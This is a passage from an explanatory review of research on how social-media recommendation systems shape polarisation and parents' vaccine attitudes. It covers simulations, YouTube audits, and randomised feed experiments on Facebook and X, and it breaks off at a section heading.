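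*Complexity of the Online Distrust Ecosystem and its Evolution* (Illari, Restrepo and Johnson, 2023), a later paper by the same team, followed the original network of pages until September 2023. Anti-vaccine pages were still prominent among the 20 pages with the highest betweenness centrality. Many pages had dropped out of the top 20 since November 2020 and others had replaced them, but the mix of views had remained remarkably consistent. These findings show more clearly that anti-vaccine pages kept their prominence than that they took over. Because the study started from the pages that existed in 2019, it can't show how much of the wider vaccine debate on Facebook had moved to newer pages or to groups.

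Illari and colleagues also wrote that they "cannot yet offer such a mathematical theory" of how the network evolves. Restrepo and Johnson had worked on the 2020 forecast, which relied on a theory of that kind. This is a good reason to treat the ten-year figure as a warning about the direction of the trend in 2019, not as a date to plan around.

CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low* reported that kindergarten vaccination in the United States fell again in the 2025–26 school year, which is consistent with the forecast, while exemptions reached a record high. According to KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026), more than three quarters of states were below the 95% target for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

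These figures don't show that anti-vaccine views dominate, even offline, because a state where 94% of kindergartners have had the vaccine also misses the target. Nor can the figures confirm the forecast. It concerned views on Facebook, and vaccination rates also depend on state laws, access to doctors and what politicians tell parents. A proper test would use follower counts and posts from a new sample of Facebook pages and groups in 2030, with a definition of dominance that researchers had agreed on before looking at the data.

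## Simulations of recommendation and opinion influencing each other

Some researchers simulate individual users along with the software that chooses their content, because each can change the other. If a mother clicks on an article that questions vaccines, the software shows her more articles like it. These may make her more doubtful and so more likely to click on the next one, which also affects what the software recommends. Researchers use these simulations to find out when such a loop produces polarisation, which usually means people's opinions spread apart or split into opposing camps.

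### One user and one recommendation system

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reduced the loop to a few short rules. They had a reader of political news in mind, but the rules suit any issue with two sides. Suppose that an opinion of −1 means complete trust in vaccines and +1 means complete rejection. Every article is either for vaccines (−1) or against them (+1). With the weights from one of their simulations, each article changes the reader's opinion as follows:

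new opinion = 0.15 × starting opinion + 0.70 × current opinion + 0.15 × article's position

The chance that she clicks is (1 + opinion × position) ÷ 2, so she is more likely to click on articles she agrees with. The software first recommends one article of each kind. After that, 95% of the time it recommends whichever kind has the higher click rate, and 5% of the time it recommends the other kind.

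The table follows a mother who starts with a mild doubt of 0.30. The clicks are invented, but each is the likelier outcome.

| Round | Article | Chance of a click | Clicks? | Opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Against vaccines (trial) | 65% | Yes | 0.405 |
| 2 | For vaccines (trial) | 30% | No | 0.179 |
| 3 | Against vaccines | 59% | Yes | 0.320 |
| 4 | Against vaccines | 66% | Yes | 0.419 |

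In round 1, for example, the new opinion is (0.15 × 0.30) + (0.70 × 0.30) + (0.15 × 1) = 0.405. By round 3, the click rate is 100% for anti-vaccine articles and 0% for pro-vaccine articles, so the software nearly always recommends anti-vaccine articles. If this continues, her opinion settles at around 0.60, twice as far from neutral as it started.

Luck also matters. She had about a one in ten chance of ignoring the first article and clicking on the second. The software would then have started recommending pro-vaccine articles, and her opinion could have settled at around −0.30.

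Rossi and colleagues assume that seeing a headline is enough to influence her, so her opinion changes whether or not she clicks. Clicks matter only because they affect later recommendations. Under this assumption, any lasting bias in her opinion must come from the software.

The bias disappears when the software picks every article at random. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show what happens when only some picks are random, for a mother whose feed has settled on anti-vaccine articles.

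| How often the software recommends the less-clicked kind | Long-run opinion | Articles she clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 77% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 50% (random) | 0.15 | 50% |

Going from 5% to 25% removes 44% of the software's effect on her opinion but also 63% of the extra clicks it generates, so a company that wants clicks has little reason to make this change.

The model has no moderate articles, and leaving them out can greatly affect how polarised users become. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users, with Covid vaccination as an example topic. Their recommender selected content based on what each user had liked, how long the user had watched it, and what was popular with everyone. When it could offer only the two extremes, users became highly polarised. When a single neutral option was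 added, it went viral and drew users towards the middle. With 11 or more positions available, most users got content close to what they already thought, and their opinions barely changed.

With 11 positions, polarisation also depended on the weight given to popularity, rising when popularity counted for less than half of the software's score and falling when it counted for more.

Viral posts may not be good for parenting communities, even if they reduce polarisation. In Davidson and Ye's simulation, users like content that matches their opinions, so neutral content can become the most popular when most users are moderate. Nobody in the simulation boosts a post by arguing with it, as people could under Facebook's 2018 weights. In one run, the viral content was slightly to one side of neutral, and opinions gathered around it. If an alarming post about vaccines went viral instead, polarisation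 might still fall, but only because more parents had come to believe the post.

### Friends of friends

A recommendation system can polarise people without any information about their opinions. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) simulates software that suggests new contacts who share many of a user's existing ones. If a mother knows Ana and Ana knows Beth, the software suggests Beth. In the simulation, many such suggestions produced tight-knit groups whose members mostly influenced one another, even though nobody was trying to avoid disagreement.

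Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extended this model. Leaving out a small amount of random noise, their rule for shared contacts is:

chance of suggesting someone ∝ (number of shared contacts)^η

The exponent η sets how strongly the software favours people who share contacts with the mother. If it can suggest either Beth, who shares four contacts with her, or Carla, who shares one, it picks Beth 50% of the time when η is 0, 80% when η is 1 and 98% when η is 3. The mother always accepts the suggestion and, because her attention is limited, drops one of her old contacts at random.

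People's opinions then move with those of their contacts:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × each contact's opinion)

The tanh function limits how much any one extreme contact can influence a person. Nobody moves away from a person they disagree with. Dantas Franco and colleagues chose these numbers so that people always end up agreeing if their contacts stay fixed or change at random, provided the network stays connected. Any lasting division therefore comes from the recommendations.

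Polarisation did not appear when the software only weakly favoured similar people. Agreement broke down at an exponent of about 1 when the software mostly matched people by opinion, but only above 1 when it mostly used shared contacts. Strong matching by opinion produced two groups of similar size, while strong matching by shared contacts produced one large group and many small ones that opposed it.

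With the numbers above, though, a population that agrees settles at an extreme opinion, about 9.95 or −9.95 on a scale from −10 to 10. A town where every parent rejected vaccines would therefore count as having no polarisation.

Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore measured extremeness separately. When the software strongly matched people by opinion, giving some weight to shared contacts kept the network in one piece and made opinions less extreme, presumably because a friend of a friend sometimes disagrees with you. Santos, Lelkes and Levin instead proposed suggesting people with few shared contacts. This moderated opinions even when some simulated people reacted to opponents by shifting their own opinions further away.

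*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) tested friend-of-a-friend suggestions with a voter model, in which people copy a contact's opinion or replace the contact. In this model too, the suggestions increased polarisation compared with letting people connect with anyone who shared their opinion, and they broke the network into many small pieces. The result is more credible because it does not depend on one particular rule for changing opinions. Perra and Rocha (2019), in *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, also found that the effect of filtering depended heavily on how people's social ties were organised.

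### Platforms populated by language models

These simulations represent each person as little more than a number and a list of contacts. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) instead used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play 500 users. Each user's age, income, religion, party and interests came from an American election survey, and the model added a biography. At each step, a user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't follow.

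After 10,000 steps, about 92% of follows linked people on the same political side, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 across the five runs and was 0.01 in one of them.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform doesn't quite support this, because half of each feed was strangers' popular posts. The version that showed strangers' posts in time order is a better test. There, the most popular user's following fell from 203 to 56, but political sorting did not decrease. Sorting can therefore arise without engagement-based ranking, at least among these simulated users.

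None of the five other changes in the simulation removed the sorting. Showing people more posts from the other party had little effect. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning worked best, but it only reduced the share of same-side follows from about 92% to 87%, and it concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing posts in time order also had a drawback, since it strengthened the link between partisanship and popularity.

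These results show whom the simulated users followed, but not whether any of them changed their minds. They may also reflect what language models have learned about partisans. A model told to play a committed Republican may follow other Republicans because it has learned to associate that behavior with such a character. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other language models, but those could easily share the same stereotypes. Running the simulation without the party in each user's description would help show how much of the sorting comes from the prompt.

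### Preventing and reversing polarised discussion

A platform usually acts after a problem has become obvious, so it matters whether a measure that prevents polarisation can also undo it. Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart (2026), in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse*, tested this in June 2026 with 100 simulated people discussing two topics. Each person remembers recent posts and treats those whose views are closer than average as an in-group and everyone else as an out-group. With the standard settings, people prefer to post opinions that score highly on:

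0.36 × distance from out-group − 0.24 × distance from in-group − 0.40 × distance from own past posts − penalties

The simulation applies a penalty of 0.5 to opinions outside a fixed range set by the platform, much like a moderation rule. It applies a separate penalty of 0.5 to opinions outside the range people have recently been expressing, much like disapproval from other users. Klingborg and colleagues use "runaway polarization" to mean that people split into camps and a substantial number of opinions move outside the platform's range. This tended to happen when at least two of three conditions held: one topic dominated discussion, people cared little about being consistent, and they cared little about fitting in with their in-group.

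The researchers made each change after about two simulated years.

| Change | Effect on prevention | Cases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the platform's penalty about 100-fold | Prevents 80–100% | 52% |
| Give both topics equal attention | Prevents 80–100% | None |
| Amplify influential moderates | Prevents 80–100% | All |
| Widen the accepted range | Prevents 23% | None |
| Narrow the accepted range | Increases cases by 83% | None |

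The difference between preventing and reversing polarisation was clearest for equal attention, which worked well as prevention but failed once people had polarised. In further tests, it sometimes reversed polarisation if it began very soon after the onset and people had many identities.

A narrower range seems to fail partly because the penalty is the same size however far outside the range an opinion is. Someone just outside has a reason to come back, but someone far outside gets the same penalty whether their opinion becomes slightly milder or slightly more extreme. A narrow range puts more people far outside. The fixed penalty may also be why making it huge reversed only about half of cases. A platform might do better if its penalties increased with the severity of a post.

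The success of influential moderates is unsurprising, given how much influence Klingborg and colleagues gave them. They assumed that everyone considers these people part of their in-group, and represented them as a pull towards the centre with a weight of 1, equal to the other three weights combined (0.36 + 0.24 + 0.40). More encouragingly, a pull of just over 0.3 was often enough for prevention. But for vaccines, a platform would need to find people whom both worried parents and paediatricians trust, and the researchers acknowledge that polarisation may leave few such people.

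Even successful reversals were partly superficial. Each simulated person has two identities, such as parent and feminist, and can hold a different opinion in each. After the penalty went up or moderates became prominent, people often stopped posting under the identity with the extreme opinion and posted under the other one. They kept the extreme opinion, which was more extreme the longer the platform had waited to act. Similarly, a mother might stop posting about vaccines in her baby-food group but remain just as afraid of them.

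### How people change their minds

All these results depend on an assumption about how people react to views they don't share. Suppose the mother, whose opinion is 0.30, reads a post by a paediatrician whose opinion is −0.50. The table applies three common rules for how she might react, using invented numbers.

| Rule | Her new opinion |
|---|---|
| She moves halfway towards the paediatrician | −0.10 |
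| She listens only to people within 0.50 of her own opinion | 0.30 |
| She moves away by a tenth of the distance between them | 0.38 |

Showing her the post helps under the first rule, does nothing under the second and backfires under the third. The results of the coupling model of parents' concern similarly depended on whether one number was positive or negative.

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) used the second kind of rule in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* and found that software which favours contact between similar people splits opinions further. *Differentiation without Distancing* describes another route, in which people form two camps without anyone moving away from anyone else, because they keep hearing arguments from like-minded people. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* reports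 Mäs and Bischofberger's finding that whether personalisation increases polarisation depends largely on the opinion rule.

The size of the effect also depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, each headline has a weight of 0.15, and the software shifts the mother's long-run opinion by 0.45 compared with random articles. If each headline's weight were 0.01 and her starting opinion kept its weight of 0.15, the same loop would shift her opinion by only 0.06.

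Researchers can choose such numbers by fitting a model to data from a platform, as *The drivers of online polarization* (2022) did. This is better than guessing, but several models can fit the same data. Personalised articles, friend-of-a-friend suggestions and people's own choices of whom to follow can all produce divided communities in simulations. Researchers therefore can't tell from a map of divided parenting pages which of these caused the division.

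A simulation can establish only that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. Santos, Lelkes and Levin showed that software can divide people without using their opinions, so it would not have to detect anti-vaccine views to create anti-vaccine clusters. They did not show that this happened on Facebook. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommendation systems, found no consistent link between these systems and polarisation, and more evidence about what people see than about whether their attitudes change.

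Simulations may be most useful for deciding what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares several platform changes on simulated users first, because browser-extension studies are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. But a change that fails in a simulation could still work on real parents if the simulation has the wrong rule for how they change their minds.

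## Experiments on what algorithms do and what users choose

Researchers can record what real people watch and read instead of simulating them, but such records mix the software's influence with people's own preferences. Suppose a mother watches 100 YouTube videos after giving birth, and 2 of the first 50 cast doubt on vaccines, compared with 10 of the next 50. YouTube may have recommended the extra videos, but she may also have searched for them or followed links from a friend.

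Even if she clicked on a recommendation each time, she might have searched for similar videos if YouTube had offered none. YouTube also chose its recommendations partly from what she had already watched. To measure the effect of the recommendations, researchers need to know what she would have watched without them, which they can't observe.

Researchers have tried to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices in several ways. One is the sock-puppet audit, which Facebook used in its test with an invented user, Carol Smith. Another uses counterfactual bots, which copy a real person's viewing history and then follow recommendations. Researchers compare what the bots watch with what the person went on to watch. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign real people different feeds. The groups then have the same preferences on average, so a later difference between them should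 come from the feeds.

### The dispute over YouTube

YouTube became the main test case because critics said it led viewers down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. *Systematic review*, a survey of the early research, also concluded that YouTube's recommendations could lead viewers to problematic content.

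Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran the largest of these audits, with 100,000 sock puppets. Each one watched 30 seconds of 100 videos from a single political position, from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded its homepage and let it follow YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos. They scored each video by looking at who had shared it on Twitter:

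slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

R and L are the numbers of prominent right-wing and left-wing figures whom those people followed. If they followed 30 on the right and 10 on the left, the video scores 0.5.

YouTube mostly recommended videos similar to those the accounts had watched. The top homepage suggestion was a very right-wing video 65.5% of the time for very right-wing accounts, and a very left-wing one 58% of the time for very left-wing accounts. But the videos hardly became more extreme as the accounts kept watching. The average slant of the matching videos went from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing ones.

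The share of suggestions from channels on a list of "problematic" ones rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. That is still a small share, yet 36% of the accounts received at least one such suggestion. Small chances add up over a long session. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 2% chance, about a third of accounts will get at least one:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The list was broad, with categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" alongside "QAnon", so the result does not necessarily mean that a third of accounts got anything dangerous. Haroon and colleagues also note that their accounts accepted every suggestion and that they had no data on what real users click.

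Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) collected such data for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers looked at extremist channels and at somewhat milder ones they called "alternative". They defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and counted how many cases remained as they added each one.

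| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most of the viewing came from people who had already chosen this material. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of such channels, and 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. About half of visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example from links on other social media. The viewers also tended to have expressed hostility towards women or racial minorities in a survey two years earlier.

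The last two conditions probably leave out some of the software's influence. If someone accepts a recommendation in August, subscribes, and watches 50 more of the channel's videos by December, only the first visit counts as a rabbit hole. Someone who subscribed in 2018 because of a recommendation doesn't count at all. Chen and colleagues therefore call their figures a lower bound. They also note that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce "borderline" content, so their data can't show whether the critics were right about the earlier system.

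These results are compatible with the audit because Haroon and colleagues counted an account as soon as YouTube offered it a problematic channel, while Chen and colleagues counted people only if they clicked.

### Replaying real viewing histories

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to combine the strengths of both methods. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then carried on with the next 60 videos the person had really watched. The others followed fixed rules, choosing the top suggestion beside the video, a random suggestion from the same list, or a random video from the homepage.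 The researchers calculated:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos

Under all three rules, people watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and larger for those with more far-right videos in their history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

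This conclusion depends on what "without the algorithm" means. Suppose YouTube lists 20 videos beside the one the mother is watching, and 2 of them question vaccines. A bot that picks at random will choose one of those 10% of the time. If the mother is worried about vaccines, she might choose one every time. She would then watch ten times as many such videos as the bot, so by this method the recommendations would appear to moderate her viewing. But she found the videos in YouTube's list, and without it she might have found none. The experiment shows that people choose more partisan videos than the software would choose for them, but it does not show that they would watch as many without recommendations. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the preferences in their viewing histories.

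A second experiment avoids some of this difficulty by measuring how quickly YouTube responds when a person's tastes change. The bots watched 30 far-right videos, then switched to videos from the history of someone who watched moderate ones. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the list beside the video after 30 to 40 more videos. A few were still on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos before switching. If recommendations for vaccine videos work the same way, a mother who loses interest in them could still see some whenever she opens YouTube.

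The researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They also used only desktop histories, so the figures may not apply to phones. Recommendations for short videos, which many people watch on phones, may also work differently. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election and found that the recommendations shifted to other topics almost immediately, mostly entertainment.

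Findings about YouTube may not apply to other platforms. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a study that found TikTok moved users towards far-right content they had not looked for. The 2026 audit uses a language model to play the user, so the account responds to relevant videos throughout the test. This is closer to how a worried parent behaves than training an account on 100 videos and then following its recommendations regardless of content.

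### Testing whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change people's minds, which none of the YouTube studies described so far had measured. They ran four randomised experiments with 8,883 people on a website that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Half of them got two recommendations that agreed with the last video and two that disagreed, while the others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

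The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose about 6 percentage points more liberal videos than they did from balanced lists, and conservatives chose about 12 points fewer. Opinions barely changed. In the few cases where the researchers found an effect, it was 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average would shift by 0.03 if 12% of people moved one step on every five-point question and no one else changed their answers.

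In the fourth experiment, the researchers created a rabbit hole by showing some participants videos about the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme. Others watched a sequence that stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

The viewing sessions lasted only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out an effect over months or years. Nearly 90% of participants in the fourth experiment said they had learned something new. Someone who picks up a supposed fact about vaccines from a video may not change her overall opinion that day, but may remember it at her child's next appointment.

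### Turning off Facebook's ranking

During the 2020 US election, Meta allowed a much longer test, which ran for three months from 24 September to 23 December. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual ranking.

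People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer posts with insults or slurs, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But after three months, the researchers found no significant difference in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on political issues, or in how they felt about the other side.

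Related experiments had similar results. In one, researchers stopped people from seeing any reshared posts, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes. In another, they reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Neither changed political attitudes, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

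The finding about untrustworthy sources suggested that Facebook's ranking protected people from misinformation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objected that Facebook was not using its normal ranking at the time. Around the election, the company had made 63 temporary emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, which included pushing down news from untrustworthy sources. In a separate set of Facebook data, the paper found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% from early November until March 2021.

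A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with ranking than in the chronological feed. If the chronological share is 100, the ranked share is 59.1. Suppose that the emergency measures had cut it by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, the ranked share would have been:

59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

Ranking would still have reduced the untrustworthy share, but by 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. The correction's size is also uncertain because the two teams measured trustworthiness differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts by users whom Facebook had repeatedly flagged.

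The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. They stood by their overall conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means readers can't apply the result to Facebook's usual ranking.

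The dispute was more awkward because Meta had funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, although it had no right to approve the paper before publication. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

The criticism weakens the finding about attitudes less. If Facebook's ordinary ranking let through more untrustworthy content, switching to a chronological feed in an ordinary month would have changed people's exposure to that content less. That gives no reason to expect a bigger change in their opinions.

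### Turning X's ranking on and off

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiment had already been using ranked feeds, so the researchers could only test the effect of turning ranking off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning it on as well as off. In 2023, X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, about three quarters of whom had been using the ranked feed, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer.

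The table shows how each switch changed people's answers compared with those of people who kept their old feed. The changes are in standard deviations, as in Milli and colleagues' earlier audit of Twitter.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
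| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching ranking on were statistically significant except the last. For example, 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological one. None of the effects of switching ranking off were significant, and a small sample isn't the reason, because about three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment.

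The researchers also compared the two feeds directly. Ranking made posts by news organisations 58% less common and posts by political activists 27% more common. It increased conservative posts by about 20% and liberal posts by 3%.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects were one-sided because ranking changes whom people follow. After switching to the ranked feed, people were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. The researchers found that chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to ranking than for people who had not.

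This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. Nearly 12% of those who switched to ranking followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of about ten people. People who had chosen a chronological feed were also slightly older and more educated than other users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but these people may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as being unusually open to new accounts.

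### How the findings fit together

In the experiments on both Facebook and X, taking away people's ranked feed did not change their political attitudes. Only Gauthier and colleagues tested what happens when people start using one.

An experiment that turns ranking off may give a different result from one that turns it on. Suppose the mother follows 20 accounts, none of them anti-vaccine. Ranking shows her posts by five anti-vaccine accounts, and she follows those too. If a researcher then switches her to a chronological feed, and all 25 accounts post equally often, the five still write 20% of the posts she sees. If she had never had the ranked feed, the figure might have stayed at zero. A researcher who only turns ranking off would find no effect on this part of her feed.

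The platforms also ranked posts differently. The chronological feed contained more political content than the ranked feed on Facebook, but less on X. So an experiment can only test a particular company's ranking at a particular time, and X has replaced its ranking model since 2023.

Opinions about current events probably change more easily than party loyalties. Switching on X's ranking affected views of the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine, but not partisanship or dislike of the other side. It is therefore consistent that party feeling did not change on Facebook while some opinions changed on X.

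The YouTube studies mostly measured exposure and covered the years after the 2019 changes. They suggest that YouTube rarely steered people toward extreme channels if they had shown no interest in them, but regularly showed such channels to people who had. That could be true even if X's ranking changed some opinions, because X mixed posts from strangers with posts from accounts people followed, and made it easy to follow the strangers.

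None of the randomised experiments could detect the effect on supply that Clementson describes, because both groups drew on the same stock of posts.

### Applying the results to parents

None of these studies specifically recruited parents, and none of the opinion experiments asked about vaccines. Liu and colleagues considered studying vaccine scepticism but thought that showing people sceptical videos would raise serious ethical problems, so they chose gun control and the minimum wage. They suggested that opinions on less prominent issues might be easier to change. A first-time mother may never have thought about the rotavirus vaccine before her baby is due for it, so the small effects on opinions about gun control are weak evidence that recommendations wouldn't affect her opinion of the vaccine.

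New parents are in some ways more like the people who switched X's ranking on than those who switched it off. They may have used ranked feeds for years, but they are choosing for the first time whom to follow for advice about babies. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about how the effect lasts, a platform that wanted to protect parents would need to act during pregnancy or soon after the birth, because changing the feed a year later would leave in place the groups and accounts they had already chosen to follow.

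A platform could test this with the kind of experiment suggested for Crunchy Moms, turning off all group and account suggestions for a random half of expectant parents who agreed to take part. The experiment would not show anyone extra misinformation, but it would have to be large. If 3% of parents normally joined an anti-vaccine group and 2% did so without suggestions, researchers would need about 3,800 parents in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than six times as many as Gauthier and colleagues had in each half of the group that started on a chronological feed.

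They would also need to look beyond averages, because Chen and colleagues found that a very small minority watched most of the extreme videos. If recommendations raised distrust in vaccines by 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale among 5% of mothers and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.02, which is at the limit of what Liu and colleagues' experiments could reliably detect.

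## From exposure to vaccination decisions

A mother can see a hundred posts against vaccines and still have her baby vaccinated. Before a recommendation leads to a child going unvaccinated, a parent normally has to see the post, pay attention to it, believe what it claims or implies, decide against the vaccine and act on that decision. The experiments on Facebook, YouTube and X measured exposure or opinion, but not whether parents vaccinated their children.

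The table follows 10,000 mothers through these steps, with invented numbers.

| Step | Share continuing from the step before | Mothers left |
|---|---|---|
| Sees an anti-vaccine post | 30% | 3,000 |
| Reads it | 40% | 1,200 |
| Believes it | 20% | 240 |
| Intends to skip a vaccine because of it | 15% | 36 |
| Skips the vaccine | 50% | 18 |

Halving any one of the shares halves the number of missed vaccines. A platform that showed the post to half as many mothers would therefore prevent as many missed vaccines as doctors who changed the minds of half of the 36 mothers planning to refuse.

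Real parents don't always follow this order. A mother who doesn't believe the post may still put off the appointment because it made her uneasy. Behaviour can also come before belief. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a review for the American Psychological Association, cites an analysis in which people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted their later belief in Covid conspiracy theories. Similarly, a mother who has already missed a vaccine may look for reasons to justify it, and the software may then suggest a group that offers many.

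### Evidence for each step

Average exposure to problematic content seems to be fairly low. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* that people commonly overestimate both this exposure and how much algorithms are responsible for it.

Attention is harder to measure than exposure, because a view count shows only that a link appeared in someone's feed, not whether they read the article. Most people probably see only the headline and never click through.

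Repetition makes a claim seem truer, mostly during the first few exposures. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. This makes sense, since a mother can believe a false claim about a vaccine's side effects and still think measles is worse.

Few studies measure what people do after exposure. One that did found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine reduced childhood immunisation in Italy. This is the closest evidence to the decision parents face, but it concerns news coverage in general, not recommendations. Another study, covering 166 countries from 2000 to 2018, found that a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation on social media was associated with a fall of about two percentage points a year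 in the average vaccination rate. Countries with more disinformation may also have had other problems that kept children from being vaccinated.

An experiment testing whether group suggestions affect vaccination would need a very large sample. If 8.5% of children missed a vaccine when their parents received suggestions, compared with 8% when their parents did not, researchers would need about 47,500 parents in each half of the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 12 times as many as they would need to test whether suggestions lead parents to join anti-vaccine groups.

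### An early trial on intentions

It is much easier to ask people what they intend to do than to track what they actually do. In *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) report a randomised trial they ran in Britain and the United States in September 2020, before any Covid vaccine was available there. Some participants saw five social media posts containing misinformation about the vaccines.

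At the start, 54.1% of British and 42.5% of American participants said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine to protect themselves. According to a University of Washington summary, misinformation reduced intent among these people by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States.

The trial provided good early evidence that false posts can change stated intentions. But someone who moved from "definitely" to a less certain answer may still have got vaccinated a few months later. Because the researchers showed participants the posts, the trial also couldn't measure how often Facebook would have shown them to anyone. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the trial couldn't replicate a real platform.

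### Views multiplied by persuasion

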